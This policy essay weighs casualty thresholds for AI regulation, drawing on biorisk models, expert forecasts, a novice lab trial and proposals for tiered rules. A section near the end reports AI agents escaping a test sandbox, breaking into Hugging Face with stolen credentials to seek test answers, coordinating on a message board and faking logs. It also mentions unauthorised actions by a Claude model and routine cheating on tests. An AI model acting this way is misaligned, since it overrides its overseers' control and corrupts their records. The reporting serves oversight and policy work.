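He then imagined an AI system that raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could do the laboratory work from 1 per cent to 11 per cent, and that also helps them plan. He assumed it would help trained biologists too, and that better odds would tempt more graduates to try. These are his results before any safeguards, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

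| | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The extra 12,000 deaths a year are a small addition to the existing danger from pandemics. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated future outbreaks and estimated that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, about 200 times as many.

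The figures in the last row, which Righetti calls expected deaths, are the medians of his simulation results rather than the averages. A few simulations with enormous tolls pull the average up. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about four times the median in both columns. A regulator that set a limit on expected deaths would have to specify whether it meant the median or the average.

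The model doesn't give a separate probability for a million deaths, but its assumptions imply a rough one. Righetti assumed that an epidemic of this kind would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people, with an average of 2.5 million. If death tolls are distributed symmetrically across that range on a logarithmic scale, half of these epidemics would kill more than a million people, and the annual chance of such an epidemic with this kind of AI would be about one in 190. If the probability of a toll above x instead falls roughly as 1/x within that range, only one epidemic in 11 would kill more than a million, and the annual chance would be about one in 1,000.

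His sources also disagree about the deadliest epidemics. The records of past epidemics that he relied on most imply an average toll of between 1 million and 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million, so much of the estimated toll comes from events that have hardly ever occurred.

### How many people would try

Righetti expects the number of people who would make an attempt to be one of the hardest of the six inputs to estimate. He settled on 0.03 attempts a year per million people for science graduates. The historical cases he thought comparable suggest about 0.01, and attempts to assassinate US presidents, which he also used as a comparison, suggest 0.1. Answers to a survey of experts and forecasters ranged from less than 0.01 to 100.

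Public records also miss attempts that police stopped early or that people abandoned. They show about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Motives also change, and terrorists copy each other, so the rate from a quiet decade may be a poor guide to the next one.

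People who study the problem disagree about what the rarity of attacks means. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says that "most people don't want to do terrorism" and that those who do seldom have the skill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about the people who lack only the skill. Both can be right about the past, but they would disagree about a future in which AI supplies the skill. A record of failed or absent attacks can't show how many people gave up because the task was too hard.

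The inputs are not independent. When Righetti raised only the share of graduates who could do the laboratory work, to 10 per cent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their willingness to try, to one per million, they stayed below 33,000. When he raised both, they exceeded 100,000. An analyst who measures uplift but assumes that the number of attackers stays the same could therefore miss most of the increase.

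Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model. Their middle estimates were close to Righetti's, with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic without the AI and 0.6 per cent with it. This agreement supports his estimates less than independent forecasts would, because the reviewers had read his reasoning and could have anchored on his numbers. Individual answers varied so much that some reviewers' 90 per cent ranges did not overlap. Uncertainty grew at each stage, from about tenfold for the number of capable people to a hundredfold for the chance of an epidemic and a thousandfold for expected deaths.

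### What a larger group of experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked for the final probability directly. In 2025 it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises their answers about large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised it for 13 possible advances in AI. The middle expert answers included these:

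| Assumption | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep the most capable models off the open internet and protect them against tricks that get around their refusals, and the law would require firms that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. Experts expected these measures to remove most of the added risk, even though the AI's abilities would be the same.

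Extrapolating from 100,000 deaths to a million again requires an assumption about how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. The 1.5 per cent estimate for 100,000 deaths becomes 0.15 per cent if the probability falls as 1/x, and about 0.47 per cent if it falls as one over the square root of x. These results differ only threefold because a million is just ten times 100,000. A question about 100,000 deaths is therefore more useful for estimating the chance of a million than a question about 50.

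Most of the study's participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers put the risk at 1.5 per cent once AI reached that level. When the institute later surveyed 77 people, 47 of them experts, about a similar kind of outbreak, the median answer was still 0.3 per cent. The questions differed, since the later one also counted $1 trillion of damage, but the first group may have imagined that an AI with such a high score would also be good at helping people in a real laboratory.

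### Testing novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested that assumption. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from three companies, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They did not give either group instructions or tell them which materials to use.

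The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

The trial had too few successes to rule out that AI helped. The 95 per cent range for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent.

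Other results in the trial suggest some benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

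The trial, of which Righetti is a senior author, can't quite rule out the system in his scenario either. His scenario requires a rise of 10 percentage points in a similar trial. At the top of the range, multiplying 6.6 per cent by 2.62 gives about 17 per cent, a rise of nearly 11 points. The comparison is loose, because his trial would last three months and involve a harder task.

Tests on a computer give very different results. According to METR (2026), o3 did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on computer-based biology problems. Using 4.16 in the simple model instead of the laboratory figure of 1.42 makes the extra risk about seven and a half times as high, because the system then adds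 3.16 times the original chance instead of 0.42 times. The laboratory figure is the better choice for a danger that requires practical work, but it comes from older models.

The age of the models matters because bad advice was part of the reason the AI users failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave them wrong advice. Newer models gave more accurate advice, so AI companies are steadily removing this part of the barrier. The users may also have lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people get only from practice, which better AI might not supply. No published trial appears to have repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models, so the current uplift is unknown.

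Even a perfect repeat of the novice trial would measure only one input, not how many people want to cause an epidemic or how many would die. It would also provide little evidence of how much AI helps biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience. In Righetti's estimate without advanced AI, these biologists are fewer than one in a thousand of the people modelled but account for about two-thirds of the expected attacks.

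### How well the forecasters did

The trial also made it possible to check some of the experts. Before the results came out, the 77 people in the institute's later survey predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the middle predictions with what happened:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
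| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists predicted the trial least accurately even though they knew the work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. This is a reason to distrust expert estimates of epidemic risk, which nobody can check against a trial. But it doesn't show that those estimates are too high. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a 0.18 per cent chance of a large outbreak in 2028, not far below the whole group's 0.3 per cent.

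Before they learned the results, a quarter of the forecasters put that chance at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. Afterwards, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The middle estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the spread narrowed considerably. Some of that narrowing may have come from forecasters seeing each other's answers rather than from the evidence.

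The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the internet group succeed. This fivefold uplift only about doubled their estimate of the outbreak risk, to 0.7 per cent. The institute's question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and helping novices would hardly affect accidents. Even if every attacker were a novice, so that five times the success meant five times the attacks, the total risk would rise less than fivefold. A fivefold uplift in a safety report therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the danger to the public has grown fivefold.

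### Cyberattacks and methods from nuclear engineering

The same four inputs work for cyberattacks, though the gaps in the evidence are different. Attackers break into computers every day, so insurers and security companies have data on how often people try and succeed, but they have no record of attacks that killed many people. Cyberattacks also kill indirectly. An attack may cut off a hospital's records or a city's heating, and whether people die then depends on how quickly staff restore the service.

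Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power grids killed more than 50 people once in ten years. If the frequency of attacks killing more than x people fell as 1/x, an attack would kill more than a million people once in 200,000 years. If it fell as 1/√x, that would happen about once in 1,400 years. Even excellent data on ordinary attacks would not narrow the gap between these estimates. To narrow it, engineers would have to study how long a failure could last and how far it could spread.

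Several researchers want AI companies to adopt more of probabilistic risk assessment, the method that nuclear engineers use. Ziosi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts techniques from nuclear power and aviation to identify and analyse AI risks. Analysts using the method must write down each route to a disaster, which can expose a missing safeguard even when their probability estimates are unreliable.

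This kind of calculation works less well against an attacker, who may switch to another route when a company blocks the first. AI safeguards can also fail together. If a trick gets past the refusals in one copy of a model, it will probably work on every copy, so multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can greatly understate the risk. Righetti notes that specialists have long argued over whether to use such calculations for terrorism at all. Many prefer a "semi-quantitative" approach, which combines rough numbers with a written account of the threat.

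### Whether to regulate on such estimates

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that studies of the subject were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and openness. The later work is better, especially the trial, but the final probabilities still rest on judgment. A company could exploit this by dividing each of the four inputs in the simple model by three, with uplift counted as the amount it adds. The estimated risk would fall by a factor of 81, and nobody could prove any single choice wrong. This is a serious defect in a rule that fines companies or blocks releases.

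But anyone who sets a capability threshold instead has to decide how much ability is too much, which depends on the same unknowns. Suppose a regulator required safeguards only when a trial showed that AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates to do the laboratory work. By Righetti's central estimate, a model just below that threshold that gave similar help with planning could add almost 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. Someone who finds that risk intolerable should want a lower threshold, while someone who thinks Righetti has overestimated the number of attackers tenfold could accept a higher one. Without a risk model, the two would argue about the 10 per cent figure rather than about the number of attackers or how much risk to tolerate.

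A regulator can use a risk estimate to set a capability threshold without requiring inspectors to use that estimate to decide whether a company has complied. It can publish the estimate, let critics challenge the inputs, and still give companies a test they can pass or fail. It can also express the estimate in broad bands, such as 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, which is about as much precision as the evidence allows.

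Rough estimates can sometimes show whether a system meets a limit, if the estimated risk is far enough from it. Righetti estimates that the AI in his scenario increases yearly epidemic risk by between 0.1 and 10 percentage points. Even at the lowest figure, and if only one epidemic in 11 kills more than a million people, the AI would add a one-in-11,000 chance a year of a million deaths, about 9,000 times what the extended British limit allows. To argue that the system is within the limit, a critic would have to reject the structure of the risk model, not just adjust its inputs. Showing that a weaker system meets the limit is much harder, because a company would need to establish that its AI adds less than a one-in-100-million chance a year. A trial with 153 people or a survey with a 200-fold spread can't establish that.

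## Where to put the number, what it leaves out and who decides

Nobody can estimate closely how many people an AI system could kill, so lawmakers who set a casualty threshold are mostly choosing whether to risk putting harmless systems under strict rules, by setting it low, or letting dangerous systems escape those rules, by setting it high. The candidates so far are 50 casualties in the state laws, thousands in OpenAI's policy and a million in the Schmidt formula.

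### Fifty, several thousand or a million

The table compares only the three numbers. It leaves out the computation and revenue tests and the list of causes that narrow the state laws.

| Possible deaths in one event | Dangerous systems that escape | Ordinary systems that the rule catches |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Those that harm people one at a time, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide | Many, including software for railway signals, flood barriers and hospital drug pumps |
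| 5,000 | Most of those that could help with a nerve gas attack or shut down a group of hospitals | A few, such as software that runs a large dam or a national power grid |
| 1 million | Almost all, except those that could help start an epidemic or a nuclear war, or that people could not bring back under control | Hardly any |

Thresholds also differ in how many smaller disasters are likely to come first as a warning. If the chance of a toll above x falls as 1/x, then for every disaster that kills more than a million people, there are about 200 that kill more than 5,000 and 20,000 that kill more than 50. If the chance falls as 1/√x, there are only about 14 and 141. A government that refused to act until AI had killed a million people could therefore expect between a dozen and a couple of hundred disasters with more than 5,000 deaths first. A contagious disease may give less warning. In the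 earlier example, half of the epidemics killed more than a million people, so the first one would have an even chance of being that large.

People who favour a high number usually cite the cost of the rules first. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, listed the "teams, technology, internal policies, committees to review them" that strict rules require. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his view that such costs fall hardest on young companies and could protect established ones from competition. A threshold of a million deaths would spare companies because their models are less dangerous, which is a better reason than their revenue, the test used in the state laws.

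A high threshold also lets a regulator concentrate its staff on the worst outcomes. An office with 60 specialists can assign ten to each of six models, but if the rule covers 600 models, each specialist has to watch ten. Governments that agree on little else may also agree on preventing a million deaths. Bill Gates, who wants requirements on all AI systems in the United States, told NBC that he expects China "doesn't want bioterrorism" either, according to International Business Times.

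The argument for a lower number is that a few thousand deaths are already intolerable. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and the United States responded with two wars and a new system of airport security. A threshold of one million deaths would not cover an AI system that could help someone repeat those attacks, because it is more than 300 times their death toll.

Measurement error is another reason for anyone who mainly fears a million deaths to set the working threshold well below a million. If estimates of a system's possible death toll are often wrong by a factor of 100, a system that could kill a million people may look as if it could kill only 10,000. A regulator with a threshold of a million would not regulate that system, but one with a threshold of 5,000 would.

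A high threshold would also save developers less work than it seems to, because they would run much the same tests for biological weapons at 5,000 deaths as at a million. The choice matters mainly for chemical weapons and for attacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, which could kill thousands of people but would rarely kill a million. Lawmakers who choose a million are in effect leaving those dangers to other laws.

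If there can be only one number, several thousand deaths is the most defensible threshold for the heaviest duties, such as a ban on release without adequate safeguards. It is far enough below a million to leave room for error, and it catches few ordinary products. Fifty is too low for such a ban unless other tests exclude products like railway signals and drug pumps. But it suits lighter duties, such as publishing a risk assessment, because a company covered by mistake would only have to do some extra paperwork.

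### One line or several

If the law sets a single threshold, a company gains a lot by staying just below it. Suppose the duties above the threshold cost $20 million a year. A company near it would spend almost that much on lawyers and friendly experts to show that its model belongs below. If the law spread the same duties evenly over four tiers, staying below any one boundary would save the company only about $5 million a year.

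Tiers also create more boundaries to argue about. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game the definitions in any classification scheme, and that general-purpose AI systems don't fit easily into one category. Narrow tiers would make these problems worse. Estimates of death tolls are so rough that tiers less than ten times apart would mostly produce disputes.

Here is one way to arrange them, using the three numbers already in circulation:

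| Possible deaths in one event | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Any | Report serious loss of control and break-ins, whether or not anyone is hurt |
| More than 50 | Assess the risk and publish a summary |
| More than 5,000 | Pass an outside review of safeguards before release |
| More than 1 million | Get government permission, with military-grade protection against theft |

The top tier resembles Schmidt's computers on an army base. Its casualty threshold matters less than it would in a rule with only one threshold, because a system that officials wrongly placed one tier down would still face an outside review.

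An act that California passed in 2025 already allows large developers to use "multiple-tiered thresholds" for dangerous abilities. Google has also asked for tiers in its proposals for a federal law. In both cases, each developer would write its own tiers, at least at first, so two companies could put the same ability at different levels.

### Harms that no death toll records

Suppose thousands of employers use the same hiring software, and it rejects one in 50 qualified applicants because of their age. If it screens ten million qualified people a year, it rejects 200,000 of them for this reason, and hardly any will find out. Wherever a casualty threshold is set, it would put this software in the bottom tier, along with software that puts people out of work or helps a government watch its critics.

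Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) shows what a two-tier system could mean for such harms. It proposes a new regulator for frontier models, called a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which companies would fund and a federal agency would supervise. The FARO would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until experts replaced that figure with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For everything below the frontier, Google thinks the government can rely on existing law and amend it where necessary.

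Google's plan has no casualty number, but it divides AI much as the Schmidt formula does. Gregory Gondwe, who studies journalism and AI at the University of Alabama, objects to this division. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026), Gondwe argues that Google treats dramatic dangers as exceptional and the rest as familiar, and that familiarity can make the power of everyday systems harder to see.

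Gondwe's main point is that harm can build up gradually. Most laws look for a specific act, an injured person and an institution responsible for the injury. But a local newspaper may lose readers because chatbots summarise its reporting, even if no chatbot clearly copies an article. Software may assign a warehouse worker's shifts, monitor performance and recommend dismissals, with each decision too small to challenge. By the time anyone can see the pattern, Gondwe writes, the technology may be deeply embedded in the institution.

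Google would reply that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it, so the country doesn't need to "reinvent the wheel". The company also wants some new rules for everyday systems, which would ban gamified rewards in chatbots that children use and require chatbots to pause and direct users to help when they ask about self-harm. These rules directly address suicides linked to chatbots and don't depend on a death count.

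How well this reply works depends on the harm. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal but hard to prove, so applicants need access to records and a way to appeal. A regulator staffed with virologists and cybersecurity experts would add little. Job loss is different because an employer who replaces a clerk with software usually breaks no law. Google suggests better data on how AI affects work, and stronger unemployment insurance if joblessness rises. Parliaments may want to do far more, but it would be odd to do it through a safety regulator.

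The reply is weakest for the loss of political freedom. A government that uses AI to identify and silence its opponents may also control the police and write the laws, so existing law offers little protection. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. This harm also resembles a mass-casualty disaster in the way that matters most for regulation, because a country that can no longer vote its rulers out may be unable to correct the mistake. The argument for strict controls in advance therefore applies even if nobody dies.

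A law could add measures of severity other than deaths, as the EU's definition of systemic risk does by including fundamental rights. Violations of rights are difficult to measure, however. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to start with harms that are easy to count, such as deaths, but should put extra effort into developing measures for discrimination, disinformation and disruption to society. Ziosi and colleagues add that tests of a model's abilities are a poor guide to violations of rights. For example, a hiring tool can score well on every test and still be unfair when a particular employer uses it.

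### The break-in at Hugging Face

A casualty threshold can miss warning signs even of the dangers it is meant to cover. The clearest case so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters off, in a sealed environment connected to the outside only through a service that fetches software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke in with the help of stolen credentials.

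The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to a METR investigation reported by Mission Local. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI realised that its own test was the source.

Nobody died, so the event itself would have been far below a threshold of 50 deaths, let alone a million. Yet it fits two of the three causes on the state laws' list, because a model evaded its developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models, told Fortune (2026) that it was "clear evidence that society currently doesn't know how to build them fully safely". Some security experts had predicted that politicians would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The comparison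 is apt because nuclear regulators learned a great deal from that accident, although it caused no immediate deaths.

California's incident-reporting rules didn't help much either. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The state's clause on loss of control applies only if the incident causes death or bodily injury. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

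The clause on deception might have applied, because it requires no injury. The law excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not cover it, although KQED reports that it does. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state's attorney general, who is investigating, could argue that this was deception outside the exclusion, but he would also have to show that it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

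A report might not have told the public anything. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the state will publish only a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2027. Most of what outsiders know comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators whom OpenAI let in. Those investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to study whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

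The companies reacted more strongly than the law required. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, partly because of the early evidence about Astra. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Fortune (2026). In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. But nothing in the state laws would stop a company from carrying on after a warning.

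Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both of California's bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He has an interest in saying so, and SB 1047's definition of critical harm also required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill's yearly outside audits might have been more useful than its casualty clause, because an auditor can notice weak monitoring before anything escapes.

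In August, OpenAI asked California to go further and require monitoring for serious incidents, such as break-ins and access to confidential information, while companies train and evaluate their models. A year earlier, the company had written to Governor Newsom that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura thinks the new request could both protect the public and burden OpenAI's rivals. He is probably right, which is a reason to adjust the duty to the danger of the model instead of dropping it.

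A useful reporting rule would be based on what the model did. It could require a report whenever a model enters an outside computer system without permission, escapes a sealed environment or disables the monitoring of its work. The rule would need limits, because small acts of cheating are common. LawAI, which publishes commentary on AI law, cites an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on METR's hardest tests. If companies reported every attempt, officials would get more reports than they could handle. Break-ins at other companies are rare and serious enough to report every time, whatever the death toll.

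### Who should choose the number

At present, companies make most of the choices. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, each developer sets its own thresholds. Governments at the same summit said only that they intended to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards. Companies know most about what their models can do, and they can revise a threshold in a week. Mark Zuckerberg thinks the market will keep them careful, since "people aren't going to adopt it if they don't trust it".

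That argument works for harm to customers but much less well for an epidemic, because most of the people who died would never have used the product. Companies can also weaken their promises under pressure. According to KQED, the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

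Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on risk. Several proposals from 2026 would give part of that job to an expert body. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. Three days later, the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Google's FARO follows the same model.

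Such a body could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models. But Google wants the body's board to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race", and industry representatives would hold some of the seats. Gondwe would require a public-interest majority on the board, funding that the companies cannot control, public summaries of audits and limits on staff moving between the regulator and the industry. These conditions matter a great deal if the body chooses how many deaths are too many, and less if it only designs the tests.

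Legislatures have the best claim to make that choice, because voters can remove their members, but their record so far is modest. The figure of 50 came out of a bargain, and no state attached a probability to it. California's lawmakers also left the most technical question to the companies. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an amendment of July 2025 would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded their own capability thresholds. The final act instead requires summaries of risk assessments and their results.

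OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes building a federal law on the state laws, an approach that Khan (2026) calls "reverse federalism". This would presumably put the figure of 50 into federal law too, still without anyone having justified it.

Officials can also restrict models without publishing any threshold. In an August 2026 proposal for a federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claimed that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" (ARI 2026). If that is accurate, a crude public number would be better, because developers now can't tell what they have to fix, and the public can't tell whether the government is preventing deaths or favouring particular companies.

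The people who would bear the risk should have some say too. Koessler and colleagues describe three ways regulators usually decide how much risk is acceptable: they look at the risks people already take, copy the limits of other industries or compare costs with benefits. Each has problems when applied to AI. For example, people keep driving even though road crashes kill about one person in 7,000 worldwide each year. A regulator who took this rate as the public's limit would let AI kill more than a million people a year. But drivers benefit from their own journeys and can slow down or take the train, while nobody can opt out of an epidemic.

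Comparing AI with other industries is similarly difficult. American regulators compared nuclear power with coal, which also produces electricity and causes deaths. A general-purpose AI model has no obvious counterpart, because the same model may do many kinds of work, such as translation and chemistry. Comparing costs and benefits requires estimates of both, and the estimates of deaths are poor, as the previous section showed.

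Surveys could ask people what risk they would accept, but a one-in-100-million chance means little to most people, and small changes in wording can reverse their answers, as they did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. People could more easily answer whether an AI company should meet the standard of an airline, a nuclear plant or a chemical works. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels drawn from different groups. Members could hear evidence before they answer. They would still disagree, but a legislature would learn which disagreements concern values and which come from confusion about the numbers.

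The most sensible arrangement would have a legislature, after consulting the public, set the death toll and the probability it is willing to tolerate. An expert regulator would turn these into tests of what models can do and revise the tests as models change. Companies would run the tests, and independent auditors would check the results.

### When countries choose different numbers

Governments have legitimate reasons to choose different thresholds. Fifty people are about one in 8,000 of Iceland's population, and the same share of the American population would be about 42,000 people. Countries also differ in how well their hospitals could cope and in how much they expect to gain from AI.

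A strict threshold gives a country little protection from models developed elsewhere. The country can keep a model off its own market, but it cannot stop a terrorist abroad from using that model to start an epidemic that crosses its border. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that a limit on AI risk may need to count harm anywhere in the world. On its face, California's definition of catastrophic risk already does, because it doesn't say where the 50 people must be.

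Google hopes other governments will accept FARO's approval of a model instead of testing it again. This would save money, and many countries have too few specialists to test frontier models themselves. Gondwe objects that governments in Africa, Latin America and Asia would be adopting a standard that others wrote. These governments might care more about failures in local languages, or about dependence on foreign computing services, than a regulator focused on American security would.

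Governments could share evidence about AI models while each applies its own casualty threshold. A score on a virology test means the same in Nairobi as in Washington, and so does a report that a model broke out of its test environment. This would work for models that stay on their developers' servers, where a company can refuse service to one country and offer it in another, but not for models whose weights are free to download. Wiener points out that many of these already come from overseas, and once a developer in the most lenient country has published one, a stricter threshold elsewhere comes too late to prevent its release.
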